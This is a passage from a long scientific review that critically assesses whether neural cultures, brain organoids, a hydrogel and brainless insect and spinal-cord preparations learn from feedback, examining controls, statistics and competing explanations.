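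On average, the ten cultures needed fewer pulses as training went on (p < 0.01). Le Feber and colleagues suggest that the procedure may also have worked in the three cultures that did well from the start, but these cultures showed no improvement that could count as learning. Their early performance could be due to luck in choosing the electrode. An electrode that usually responds to one pulse in five may respond to only one in ten during a short test, and it would need about 11 pulses per cycle from the beginning. That leaves five clear cases of learning in 16 attempts.

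Shahaf and Marom's published curves end after 10 to 12 cycles. The cultures in the replication gave very similar results over their first ten cycles but relapsed later. The original curves therefore show that cultures improve, but not that they keep the improvement. An experimenter who stopped the replication at the 20th cycle might have concluded that training had failed in the same five cultures.

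The relapse is probably not specific to one laboratory. Le Feber and colleagues found a similar rise around cycle 18 in a curve averaged over 16 experiments, which Marom's group published later. The graph's scale hid the rise, and the paper did not discuss it. The cause of the relapse is less certain. A pulse that sets off a burst is much more likely to produce the chosen response, so the curve would also rise if the network temporarily responded less to the pulses. Le Feber and colleagues ended an experiment only when the network-wide response fell by more than 20% for three cycles in a row, so smaller or shorter dips would have gone unnoticed.

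### Change against a background of drift

Le Feber and colleagues also checked how training affected the rest of the network. They counted two electrodes as functionally connected if a spike at one changed the chance of a spike at the other shortly afterwards. Such a connection may run through several neurons. They compared the strengths of these connections in spontaneous activity before and after training. Their plasticity index is the fraction of connections that changed significantly, multiplied by the average size of the change. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every connection changes by 100%.

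| Five-hour condition | Experiments | Connections changed | Average size of change | Plasticity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 65% | 55% | 0.43 |
| Pulses at random electrodes | 4 | 35% | 57% | 0.20 |
| No stimulation | 7 | 34% | 28% | 0.10 |

Training changed many connections even in the two cultures whose performance showed no trend. The average connection strength stayed about the same because some connections grew stronger while others grew weaker.

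The difference between training and random stimulation is less certain. Le Feber and colleagues report it as significant, but only four experiments used random stimulation. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.05 if it allows for unequal spreads and about 0.15 if it assumes equal ones. The trained cultures were also younger, at 26 days on average compared with 41. They received every pulse at a site chosen for its ability to set off bursts, while the comparison group's pulses went to different sites across the array.

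The choice of site probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In one-hour tests without feedback, the index was 0.10 for a fixed site, 0.12 for random sites and 0.05 without stimulation. But none of these comparisons used a yoked culture, so they can't show how much of the extra change came from the feedback.

About a third of the connections changed over five hours without any stimulation, so an experimenter has to show that training produces more change than this drift. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, made this comparison in every experiment. They measured how much a culture changed from one undisturbed hour to the next, then applied strong stimulation and checked whether it changed more in the following hour. They tried rapid volleys across several electrodes, trains of pulses at a single electrode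 and paired pulses at two. They looked for effects on spontaneous bursts, responses across the whole array and responses at particular electrodes.

Only one protocol produced changes larger than drift, and the effect was small. The original paper named the wrong protocol because two data sets were mislabelled. In *Correction*, Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007) explain that the positive result came from cultures in which extra magnesium had reduced spontaneous bursting. This fits their suspicion that bursts interfere with lasting change, but they tested several protocols, so one could have succeeded by chance.

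These failures don't directly contradict Shahaf and Marom, because none of the protocols stopped the stimulus when the culture responded. They are a bigger problem for the stimulus regulation principle, which assumes that stimulation readily changes a network's connections. Some of the disagreement with le Feber and colleagues may come from the groups measuring different things. If some connections strengthen while others weaken, the number of bursts might stay the same. However, Wagenaar and colleagues also looked at individual responses and found little evidence of change.

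Reviewers have judged this evidence differently. Eytan, who has worked with Marom, wrote in 2011 that several groups had replicated the learning result, but acknowledged that nobody had taught a culture a sequence involving more than two neurons, or two different responses at once. He suspected that it is hard to change one pathway in a densely connected network without disturbing most of the others. A 2015 review, *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity*, still called it controversial whether cultures can learn at all.

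### Very small cultures and robots

Masumori and colleagues tested whether much smaller cultures could learn to stop a stimulus. Their cultures had 47 to 110 cells, on an array of 11,011 electrodes in a square 1.8 millimetres wide. They first scanned the array to locate individual neurons, and they estimated from the shape of each neuron's spikes whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

Their first experiment used the virtual robot that turns round when more than five of ten output neurons fire soon after a pulse. They chose output neurons that initially responded too weakly to turn it, then ran the task for ten cycles. In six closed-loop runs, the average time from the start of stimulation to the robot's turn fell quickly and stayed low. In the open loop, the time varied more and did not settle at a low level.

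The open-loop comparison may be unfair. If the robot turned whenever the pulses happened to stop, the culture could not have shortened the time even if it had learned the response perfectly. A better measure would be how soon more than five output neurons fired in each condition. Ten cycles are also too few to reveal a relapse like the one le Feber and colleagues saw.

The second experiment used a real robot, five centimetres across, in a square arena 60 centimetres wide. Every tenth of a second, each of its two distance sensors could trigger a pulse to one neuron, and a pulse was more likely when a wall was close. Each wheel had ten output neurons, whose spikes slowed it and could eventually reverse it. Masumori and colleagues counted a run as successful if the reaction time fell by at least 30% between the first and last ten minutes. Two of five runs succeeded, and a technical fault spoiled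 a sixth. Masumori and colleagues report no open-loop runs with this robot, so it isn't clear how often a 30% fall would happen by chance.

The evidence for input suppression in cultures comes mainly from the open-loop runs with the virtual robot, where pulses evoked significantly fewer spikes in the last five minutes than in the first five (p = 0.012, n = 6). The directly stimulated neurons fired about as much as before, so Masumori and colleagues concluded that these neurons' connections to the others had weakened. They found the same decline in evoked spikes in the three unsuccessful runs with the real robot (p = 0.023, n = 3).

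These p-values can't be right if the analysis used one before-and-after pair from each run. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the ranks of the differences within pairs. With six pairs, the smallest p-value it can give is 0.031, or 0.016 if the test is one-sided. With three pairs, the smallest values are 0.25 and 0.125. The analysis may have included several measurements from each run, but these would not be independent.

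The runs were not fully independent either. The six closed-loop runs with the virtual robot came from only three cultures, as did the six attempts with the real one. Two runs in the same culture share its wiring and history, so the effective sample is closer to three than to six. The results suggest that learning is possible in such small networks, but provide little evidence of how common it is.

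In the runs with the real robot, weaker responses may have caused the failures rather than resulted from them. A culture that fires strongly near a wall slows the wheels and can back the robot away, so a culture whose responses are fading will take longer to escape. Masumori and colleagues picked out these three runs because their reaction times had not improved enough, and that criterion would tend to select cultures with fading responses.

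The open-loop runs avoid this problem, but ordinary habituation could explain their results. Before their main experiments, Wagenaar and colleagues stimulated one electrode once a second for an hour and another once a minute. Responses to the faster stimulation fell clearly. When they swapped the rates, the weakened responses soon returned to their original level. Masumori and colleagues also used one pulse a second, and argue that a decline lasting more than 20 minutes points to a slow weakening of connections. But the decline Wagenaar and colleagues saw was also slow, and it disappeared when the pulses became less frequent.

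The closed-loop result also does not rule out habituation. Evoked firing increased in those cultures, but a culture that escapes quickly receives fewer pulses and has less opportunity to habituate. A simple test would be to leave the open-loop cultures unstimulated for an hour and then stimulate them again. Their responses should recover if they had habituated, but not if the connections had weakened.

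### Extra stimulation after a collision

Tessadori, Bisio and colleagues (2012), in *Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment*, added stimulation after a mistake instead of removing it after a success. Their cultures of hippocampal neurons controlled a simulated two-wheeled cart in a circular arena with obstacles. As an obstacle got closer on one side, the culture received pulses more often at that side's input site. The more spikes it then produced at the matching output site, the faster the wheel on that side turned, so a strong response to an obstacle on the left would steer the cart to the right.

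After each collision, the software moved the cart back along its path and delivered 20 pulses a second for two seconds to the input site on the side of the collision. The cart avoided obstacles better with these pulses than without them.

Tessadori and colleagues intended the stimulation to strengthen the culture's response, although the procedure looks like punishment and a culture that learned to avoid stimulation would also tend to avoid collisions. They assumed that the cart hits an obstacle when the culture responds too weakly to turn it, and that a train of pulses strengthens the path from input to output so that the cart turns harder next time. *Connecting Neurons to a Mobile Robot* (2007) describes an earlier system that used the same kind of train for much the same reason.

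The timing rule from the earlier worked example supports their reasoning. At 20 a second, the pulses are 50 milliseconds apart. An output spike 5 milliseconds after one pulse strengthens the connection by 0.774, and the next pulse weakens it by only 0.162. The pulses should therefore strengthen the path even though the culture can't stop them.

Both explanations predict fewer collisions, so the improvement is not good evidence of stimulation avoidance. Experimenters could tell the two apart by sending the train to the wrong side. The extra stimulation would still depend on collisions, so a culture that learned to avoid it should still improve. If the trains only strengthen the path they reach, a cart that keeps hitting obstacles on its left should continue to hit them.

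### Which explanation fits the cultures?

Timing-based learning fits the training experiments worst. Stimulation stops only when the chosen electrode has responded to two of the last ten pulses, and in the replication ten pulses took between 27 and 45 seconds. The first response has no immediate effect on the stimulus, and the second only cancels a pulse due several seconds later, which is far too late for the timing rule.

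Bursts are another difficulty, because Sinapayen and colleagues argue that they must be suppressed for their kind of learning to work, yet le Feber and colleagues deliberately chose stimulation sites that triggered them. Spike timing during a burst may well change connections, but those changes would be the same whether or not the pulses then stopped. Masumori and colleagues take the success of their small cultures as a sign of timing-based learning, but the stimulus regulation principle doesn't require a large network either.

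Some of the changes may not involve synapses. Yaron and colleagues cite work in which stimulation altered how spikes travelled along nerve fibres even when drugs had blocked transmission between neurons. A rule for changing connection weights would not explain this effect.

The stimulus regulation principle is easier to reconcile with the results for slow pulses, but it does not predict the relapse. It also does not easily explain why training changed connections more than random stimulation did, if that difference is real. The random pulses were on for 40% of the five hours, while a culture that responded quickly during training could be stimulated for as little as about 10% of the time. If stimulation drives the changes, that culture should have changed less than one given random pulses.

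Le Feber and colleagues' idea of a new balance accounts for more of the results. They suggest that training can change one pathway while the network is unsettled, but the whole network then reorganises and may undo the change. Continued training keeps disturbing the network until it settles into a balance that includes the chosen response. This would produce improvement, then relapse, then recovery. The cultures that never improved might have needed more time, or their balance might have excluded the response.

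This idea can fit almost any outcome, because nobody can tell in advance which responses a culture's balance will allow. Le Feber and colleagues also proposed it only after seeing the relapse. Even so, it is the best of the three explanations for these cultures, because it allows a learned response to survive the pulses that begin the next cycle.

A yoked experiment could test all three explanations. Each trained culture would have a yoked partner of the same age whose chosen electrode was equally unresponsive at the start. Training would last at least 40 cycles, to allow time for a relapse and recovery. Both cultures would then receive 200 pulses without feedback while the experimenters counted responses at the chosen electrodes.

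| Explanation | Trained culture compared with its partner | During the 200 extra pulses |
|---|---|---|
| Timing rule acting on single pulses | No better | No difference to lose |
| Stimulus regulation principle | Better at first | The advantage fades |
| New balance | Better | The advantage lasts |

The experiment would need more cultures than any of these studies used for training. If half of the trained cultures learned the response and one in ten of their partners appeared to learn it through drift, about 20 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

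## Neurons, organoids and a gel in control games

Stopping a single stimulus takes only one response at the right moment. A video game is harder because the useful response keeps changing. A game also lets experimenters set the feedback for success and failure separately, so they can test whether cultured neurons avoid stimulation in general or only certain kinds.

### Cultures that play *Pong*

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultures of cortical cells to a one-player version of the arcade game *Pong*, in which a paddle has to intercept a bouncing ball (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). The project came from Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, and several universities. Each culture had roughly a million cells, from either mouse embryos or human stem cells, on an array of about 26,000 electrodes.

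Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which of them pulsed. The pulses sped up from 4 a second with the ball at the far wall to 40 a second as it reached the paddle's side. Firing in one group of motor regions moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down.

After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 Hz for a tenth of a second, and play continued. After a miss, random electrodes pulsed at random times for four seconds, at twice the usual voltage. After four more seconds without stimulation, the ball started again in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this design on the free energy principle, so they expected the cultures to act to avoid unpredictable input.

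They ran 399 20-minute sessions. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss, which they compared between the first 5 minutes and the last 15.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Came from | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes |
| Arrays with fluid but no cells | 80 | 6 arrays | No |
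| Living cultures without stimulation | 42 | 20 cultures | No |
| Simulated noise | 38 | 3 random seeds | No |

In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture outscored every control. The human cultures had started below the empty arrays and the noise, so part of their rise only made up for a low starting score. Extra movement can't explain the improvement, because the simulated noise moved the paddle more than the neurons did and scored no better. The improvement didn't reliably carry over between sessions, and the cultures seemed to start again each time.

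The published p-values overstate how certain the result is. The p-value for the human cultures, about $4 \times 10^{-19}$, is what a paired t-test gives if all 138 sessions count as independent, but the sessions came from only 11 cultures. Starting again each session may make sessions in the same culture more independent, but the pooled test can't show how many of the 11 cultures improved.

The controls also didn't test living neurons with stimulation that was independent of hits and misses. The resting cultures received no stimulation, and the empty arrays had no neurons. These sessions alone therefore can't show that the feedback mattered.

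### A gel that improves at the same game

In a later experiment, a gel with no neurons got better at *Pong*. Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, used a disc of polyacrylamide gel, a soft, watery polymer whose ions gather quickly where an electric field is applied and spread out slowly once it stops. In a preliminary test, a 20-volt stimulus gradually raised the current at a nearby sensor from 2.0 to 2.4 milliamps. The current dropped when the stimulus stopped, but when the stimulus resumed, the current started at about the level it had reached before. The gel therefore keeps a trace of where it has been stimulated.

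Strong and colleagues divided the court into six regions and stimulated the part of the gel that matched the ball's region. Three sensors, for the top, middle and bottom of the court, measured the current. Software drew a parabola through the three readings and put the paddle at its peak. The gel's only input was the stimulation that followed the ball, with no reward or punishment.

Over 21 runs, the average rally rose from 4.3 hits to 5.1 (p = 0.00041), and the hit rate in the middle of the court rose from 50% to 60%. The overall gain is small, equivalent to a rise in hit rate from 81% to 84% if every ball had the same chance of being hit. The statistical test compares two periods, and the later one includes the peak of the performance curve. If that period was chosen with the peak in mind, the p-value is too low.

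The gel improves because ions build up where the ball has often been, and the software sends the paddle where the ions are. Strong and colleagues say that the rule for placing the paddle supplies the goal. In one control, they used recorded data to simulate a game in which the software mixed up the three sensors, for example by treating the top reading as the middle one. Scores then got worse over time. The same build-up of ions can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the rule.

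Rallies also stayed short when Strong and colleagues scrambled the link between the ball's position and the stimulation, or disconnected the stimulation. The gel's score therefore rises only when the gel receives accurate information in a closed loop. A rising score is not evidence of a goal, even with controls like these, which might seem to identify purposeful behaviour.

The cultures did not necessarily improve in the same way. In the gel, each stimulated position matches a position for the paddle, whereas Kagan and colleagues arranged the motor regions so that a pulse would not simply push the paddle towards the ball. In pilot experiments, their system sometimes recorded its own pulses as neural firing, which created an accidental shortcut, so they later ignored all motor activity whenever the software sent a pulse. The gel had no feedback about hits and misses, so a better way to distinguish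 the two cases is to check whether the cultures' improvement depends on that feedback.

### Random pulses, silence and no feedback

Kagan and colleagues tested this in a further 486 sessions, using three versions of the game:

| Version | After a hit | After a miss | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular pulses, then play continues | Random pulses, then the ball restarts | Yes |
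| Silent | Play continues | Silence, then the ball restarts | No |
| No feedback | Play continues | Play continues | No |

They scored the cultures relative to resting sessions, to allow for differences in spontaneous activity. In the last 15 minutes, the Stimulus version produced the longest rallies, and the Silent version did better than no feedback. So what happened after a hit or a miss affected how well the cultures played. The gel's mechanism can't explain this effect, which makes the comparison stronger evidence of learning from consequences than the original 399 sessions.

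In the Silent version, a miss switches off all stimulation for several seconds. Cultures in this version still outscored those for which a miss changed nothing, which is also evidence against the idea that the cultures avoid stimulation as such. If they did, they should have learned to miss. The timing rule from the earlier worked example also predicts a bias towards missing. When the ball is close to the paddle, pulses arrive 25 milliseconds apart. An output spike 5 milliseconds after a pulse strengthens its connection by 0.774 if the pulses then stop, but by only 0.304 if they continue, so spikes just before a miss should strengthen their connections the most.

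Even in the Stimulus version, a miss brought fewer pulses than continued play. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of random pulses at 5 Hz, then four seconds of silence. That comes to 20 pulses, or 160 if each of the eight electrodes ran at 5 Hz separately. Eight seconds of play would deliver about 176 pulses, and each hit adds 80 more across the eight electrodes. A culture that only reduced the number of pulses it received would therefore have missed more often, although the pulses after a miss were stronger and may have caused more firing.

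A defender of learning by stimulation avoidance could reply that the cultures did not learn to miss because the paddle's position depends on firing well before the ball arrives, too early for the timing rule to connect it with the silence. If so, the timing rule can't explain how they learned to hit, because the feedback after a hit arrives just as late.

Kagan and colleagues think unpredictability explains the difference. Even a silent miss creates some uncertainty, because the ball restarts in a random direction, while in the version without feedback the ball continues on a predictable path. The three versions would then rank by how unpredictable a miss is.

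Their measurements of neural activity don't fit this explanation as neatly. They used the information entropy of the neurons' responses, or how varied the responses were, as a proxy for surprise. Adjusted for the number of spikes, entropy rose after random pulses, as predicted. But after feedback it was even higher in the Silent version, where the cultures learned less, possibly because neurons fire less in silence and dividing by the number of spikes could then inflate the result. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the findings are not conclusive.

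The regular pulses after a hit offer another explanation. The Silent version removed them along with the random pulses, so the comparison can't show which of the two the cultures needed. A rapid volley just after a successful movement might strengthen the connections that produced that movement. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the regular pulses stabilise connections while the random ones disrupt them. But Yaron and colleagues describe earlier work by Chao and colleagues in which random background stimulation kept connections stable in both simulated and living networks, so the effect of random pulses is uncertain.

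Kagan and colleagues do not report two tests that would help show whether cultures avoid unpredictable input or stimulation in general. The first would deliver regular pulses after a miss, with the same number and voltage as the random ones. The second, an even better test, would deliver random pulses after hits and regular pulses after misses. If cultures avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to miss in this version of the game.

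In the version without feedback, the choice of electrode still depended on the ball's height relative to the paddle, so moving the paddle changed where the next pulse arrived. Kagan and colleagues call this version an open loop, which isn't quite accurate. A yoked culture would be in a true open loop. They list stimulation independent of the game as a task for future research.

### The dispute over "sentience"

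Critics objected more to the paper's title than to its controls. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to how the paper described its results. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* to charges that they had oversold the work to create "media buzz", used terms without support and left out earlier research.

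The original paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In their reply, Kagan and colleagues say they meant the word to be deflationary. Researchers working on the free energy principle give technical meanings to many everyday words besides "surprise", such as "belief", which means a probability distribution. Kagan and colleagues accept that they omitted some relevant citations, which they attribute to lack of space, and propose that future papers include glossaries. They add that less than 9% of the response to their work was negative, but this shows only that the work was popular.

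A technical definition doesn't remove the problem, because most people understand sentience as the capacity to feel, which the experiment doesn't measure. The definition is also very broad. The gel responds to stimulation, and its ions rearrange in a way that improves its score, so calling the cultures sentient but not the gel requires a narrower meaning of "adaptive" than the paper provides.

The same difficulty affects "goal-directed". The paper's abstract uses the term for the way cultures organise their activity, but its conclusion refers to "externally defined goal-directed behavior". The conclusion's wording places the goal of hitting the ball in the apparatus, where the experimenters decided what would follow a hit or a miss. If the cultures have a goal of their own, avoiding unpredictable input is a better candidate than hitting the ball.

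This does not settle the dispute over evidence. The reply contains no new data on the cultures, and better terms would not solve the problem of pooled sessions or show which pulses mattered. Someone who rejects the word "sentience" can still accept that feedback changed how the cultures played.

### A race against learning algorithms

Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, including Kagan, later studied how quickly the cultures learn. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), they compared the cultures with three reinforcement learning algorithms that train artificial neural networks: Deep Q Network, Advantage Actor-Critic and Proximal Policy Optimization. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers gave each algorithm 70 rallies of training.

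Under this limit, the cultures outperformed the algorithms on several measures of play. Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that the cultures are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from the same amount of experience.

The 70-rally limit largely determines the result, because these algorithms usually start with random connection weights and need far more rallies to learn a game. The comparison therefore supports the claim that cultures improve sooner, but not that they end up playing better. An algorithm this early in training may even play worse than a paddle that moves at random, for example by staying at one edge of the court.

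A rally is also a poor unit of experience. With eight seconds lost after each miss, 69 rallies in 20 minutes average about nine seconds of play each. The cultures' game updates 100 times a second, so each rally contains roughly 900 updates. Learners that play the same number of rallies can still receive different numbers of observations and chances to change, and better players get more of both because their rallies last longer.

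The comparison has little bearing on whether the cultures pursue a goal. The algorithms have an explicit goal, because a reward signal guides every change to their networks. Outperforming them in a short test doesn't show that a culture contains anything similar.

### Organoids that balance a pole

Organoids are small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown from stem cells. In the December 2024 preprint *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained organoids of mouse brain tissue on a standard problem in control engineering. The task is to keep a pole upright on a virtual cart by pushing the cart left or right, like balancing a ruler on your palm. An attempt ends when the pole tips more than 16 degrees.

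The researchers first stimulated neurons one at a time to see which others responded. They then chose two neurons to receive information about the pole's angle and two whose firing rates set the force on the cart. If an organoid never balanced the pole for more than 10 seconds during its first 15-minute cycle, they chose different neurons.

Training used brief bursts of stimulation to a separate group of neurons. The organoid received a burst only after an attempt had ended, and only if its average over the last five attempts was below its average over the last twenty. Robbins and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the burst:

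- **No signal:** the organoid received no training bursts.
- **Random signal:** the burst stimulated five randomly chosen neurons in a random order.
- **Adaptive signal:** a reinforcement learning algorithm chose a pair of neurons. It raised its estimate of a pair's value if the organoid improved after bursts to that pair, and lowered it if the organoid got worse.

They counted a cycle as proficient if its 90th-percentile balancing time passed a threshold of 20.5 seconds. They based this threshold on the top 1% of performances by the best random controller they had simulated. The study used 16 organoids, and the percentages in the preprint correspond to these counts:

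| Training signal | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 3 of 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, in experiments that alternated conditions | 21 of 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 64 of 141 | 45.4% |

The final paper appeared in *Cell Reports* in 2026. ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* reports its figures as 2.3% with no feedback, 4.4% with random feedback and 46% with continuous adaptive feedback. UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task*, reports a rise from 4.5% to 46%. The 46% matches the preprint's 45.4%, not its 22.8%, so the headline comparison is between random signals in one group of experiments and adaptive signals in another. The alternating experiments are a fairer test, and in them adaptive signals still did about five times as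 well as random ones.

That difference may not come entirely from the algorithm's choices. The random bursts stimulated five neurons and the adaptive bursts only two, so bursts to random pairs would have been a better control. Performance also rose and fell over several hours, so neighbouring cycles are not independent and the p-values are too low. The choice of neurons also mattered, since the best performances tended to come from experiments in which the chosen neurons had stronger direct effects on each other ($R^2 = 0.446$).

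The random signals are the most relevant to stimulation avoidance. Bursts came only after a bad run, so an organoid could reduce its stimulation by balancing the pole longer, whichever neurons the bursts reached. If stimulation avoidance were driving the learning, random bursts should have worked well. They improved balancing times only slightly compared with no bursts (p = 0.031), and each condition produced three proficient cycles.

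Even this small benefit may not reflect learning from consequences. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the organoids learned something from the random feedback, but note that rapid stimulation may change a network by itself. To separate these possibilities, they would need to give some organoids the same random bursts regardless of performance.

The random condition was partly an attempt to replicate the feedback that Kagan and colleagues had used, so its weak effect is some evidence against the idea that random stimulation after failure is an effective training signal. But the two procedures differed a great deal. In the random condition, the bursts lasted about 300 milliseconds instead of the four seconds Kagan and colleagues had used, and nothing special followed a success.

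The adaptive signals worked much better, but in that condition the goal was built into an external algorithm. It tracked how long the pole stayed up, worked out which bursts had helped and chose the next one accordingly. A burst arrives after the attempt is over, possibly many seconds after the firing that let the pole fall, and the organoid has no obvious way to connect the two. The algorithm solved this timing problem because it had a record of both.

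Robbins compares the algorithm to "an artificial coach", but a human player can understand what a coach wants, whereas these bursts change the tissue directly, whether or not anything in it represents the pole. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved in the study, noted that the organoids have "no goals to pursue". In his view, the result shows that cortical tissue can adapt without the dopamine, body and senses that usually accompany learning. The data support this claim about the tissue's capacity to change better than they support "goal-directed learning", the phrase in the preprint's title. Performance also fell back to its starting level after 45 minutes of rest, according to UC Santa Cruz.

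### *Doom* and the software around the neurons

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* reports that they did not play very well. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had combined the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and conventional software translated their firing into moves.

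This software could learn to play the game by itself. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) quotes a warning in Cole's notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head". A policy head is the part of an artificial network that chooses actions, so the decoder may start choosing the actions itself, with little influence from the neurons. Cole included settings that let others test whether the neurons make any difference. The *Pong* experiment avoided this problem because its software had no trainable decoder and used a simple rule to compare activity in the motor regions.

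Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone, which suggests that the neurons contributed something. But they could have helped without learning. A network whose connections never change can still turn its input into varied patterns of firing, and software may learn more easily from those patterns than from the original signals. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* avoids confusing this kind of help with learning. It presents its open-loop experiment, in which organoids received patterns derived from touch sensors, as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of whether organoids learn.

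## Headless insects, isolated spinal cords and whole animals

When software translates a culture's firing into moves, as in *Doom*, the software may be learning instead of the culture. Headless insects and rats with severed spinal cords don't raise this doubt, because their nerve cells move a leg through its own muscles. The experiments on these animals also include yoked controls, which most work on cultures lacks.

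### Legs that learn without a brain

A headless cockroach can still walk, and can right itself when turned over. Ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells in the segments of its body, control the legs locally. Horridge (1962), in *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects*, reasoned that if detailed information about a leg's position never leaves these ganglia, the ganglia might also have to make any lasting change in the leg's posture.

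In *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*, Horridge suspended headless cockroaches and locusts in pairs. Both insects received repeated shocks for as long as the first one's foot was below a certain height. Over about half an hour, the first insect kept its leg raised for longer and longer, so the shocks became fewer. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge rewired the pair so that each insect's leg controlled its own shocks. The first insects then received fewer shocks than their partners, especially at the start. The same happened when he trained one leg and tested another on a different segment.

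Since both insects received the same shocks during training, any later difference might seem to prove that the first had learned. In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church argued that it doesn't. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, explains the flaw. When the trained animal responds, the shocks stop for both, but when its partner responds, they continue. Ordinary differences in sensitivity can therefore favour the trained group. Suppose half of all insects raise a leg after one shock and keep it up, while the other half need ten shocks:

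| Trained insect | Yoked partner | Shocks before they stop | Trained leg | Partner's leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 1 | Up | Up |
| Sensitive | Insensitive | 1 | Up | Down |
| Insensitive | Sensitive | 10 | Up | Up |
| Insensitive | Insensitive | 10 | Up | Up |

If the four pairings are equally common, all the trained legs end up raised but only three quarters of the partners' legs do, even though no insect has learned anything.

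Horridge's retest doesn't remove this bias if the legs stay where they were at the end of training, because a raised leg starts the retest with an advantage. Willner trained headless cockroaches for six minutes, waited for up to three hours and trained them again. They received fewer shocks the second time if the wait was 30 minutes or less, but their legs were still sinking slowly back to their original position. Once he allowed for the leg's position at the start of retraining, the length of the wait made no significant difference. He calls this lingering position a "physical memory" and argues that any other way of holding the leg up would have produced the same scores.

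Posture is less likely to explain Horridge's result with a second leg. But uncontrollable shock may have made the partners worse at learning, an effect Willner also observed. To tell whether the trained insects had improved or their partners had got worse, an experimenter would need a third group that received no shocks.

Willner found better evidence of learning when he reversed the task and shocked the cockroaches for keeping a leg out of the salt solution below them. They learned to lower it. Over 15 minutes, their legs averaged 39.7 seconds per minute in the solution, 19.1 seconds more than their partners' legs. A reflex that always lifts the leg can't explain learning in both directions. With longer shocks the average rose to 48.8 seconds, but these shocks also made the leg twitch downwards, so a reflex may have contributed.

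The cockroaches soon lost whatever they had learned. Those that learned to lower a leg and were immediately retrained to lift it received 127.7 shocks on average during retraining, compared with 67.8 for those that waited 15 minutes. The old response interfered at first, but after 15 minutes Willner could find no trace of it. He preferred to "retain an open mind" about whether these animals learn.

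### Rats with isolated spinal cords

*Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord* (Grau, Barstow and Joynes, 1998) dealt with Church's objection more thoroughly. The experimenters used the master and yoked rats described earlier, with the spinal cord cut in the upper back. The cut severed the nerve fibres that carry pain signals to the brain, so the rats couldn't feel the shocks.

They scored each minute of training by the average length of a lift:

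$$\text{Average lift} = \frac{60 - \text{seconds in the solution}}{\text{number of lifts} + 1}$$

A leg that spends 5 seconds in the solution and lifts 21 times scores 2.5 seconds. Over 30 minutes, the masters' lifts grew longer and their partners' did not, so the masters' legs weren't just jerking up at each shock. This depended on the strength of the shock. The rats soon stopped responding to weak shocks, and when the shocks were very strong, the masters' legs only jerked.

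The researchers then let both groups control their own shocks, along with a third group that had not been shocked. They adjusted the shocks so that every rat initially lifted its leg with the same force. Grau, Huie and colleagues (2014) report in *Metaplasticity and behavior* that the former masters learned faster than the unshocked rats, while the former partners failed to learn at all. The results were similar when the researchers tested the opposite leg. The masters' training had therefore helped them learn, while uncontrollable shock had impaired their partners' learning.

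In a further test, the researchers delayed both the start and the end of each shock by 100 milliseconds, and the masters no longer learned. Church had recommended this kind of test because a delay weakens the link between a response and its consequence without changing the rest of the procedure.

In a more recent experiment, Aya Takeoka and colleagues at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, trained pairs of mice whose spinal cords received no input from the brain. According to Medical Xpress' *Scientists discover groups of spinal cord neurons* (2024), the mice that controlled the stimulation learned within ten minutes to keep a hind leg up. The next day they swapped roles with their yoked partners, but they still kept their legs up. Church's bias can't explain this, because it should now have favoured the other mice.

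Takeoka's group also found that learning and recall depend on different neurons. Mice did not learn if the researchers had disabled a group of neurons on the side of the cord nearest the back. A second group lies on the underside. When the researchers silenced it the day after training, the cord responded as if it had never been trained. Exciting it that day instead made the legs reach the safe position 80% faster.

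However, the memory is not entirely in the cord. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, a recent review, describes attempts to abolish the raised posture in rats after 30 minutes of training. Numbing the cord, cutting the nerve to the leg and removing the part of the cord needed for learning all failed to lower the leg, but a drug that blocks signals from nerve to muscle lowered it. Training had strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle, so a leg that stays raised immediately after training may show only something like Willner's physical memory. Faster learning on the opposite leg is better evidence of a change in the cord.

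### Punishment by a reflex

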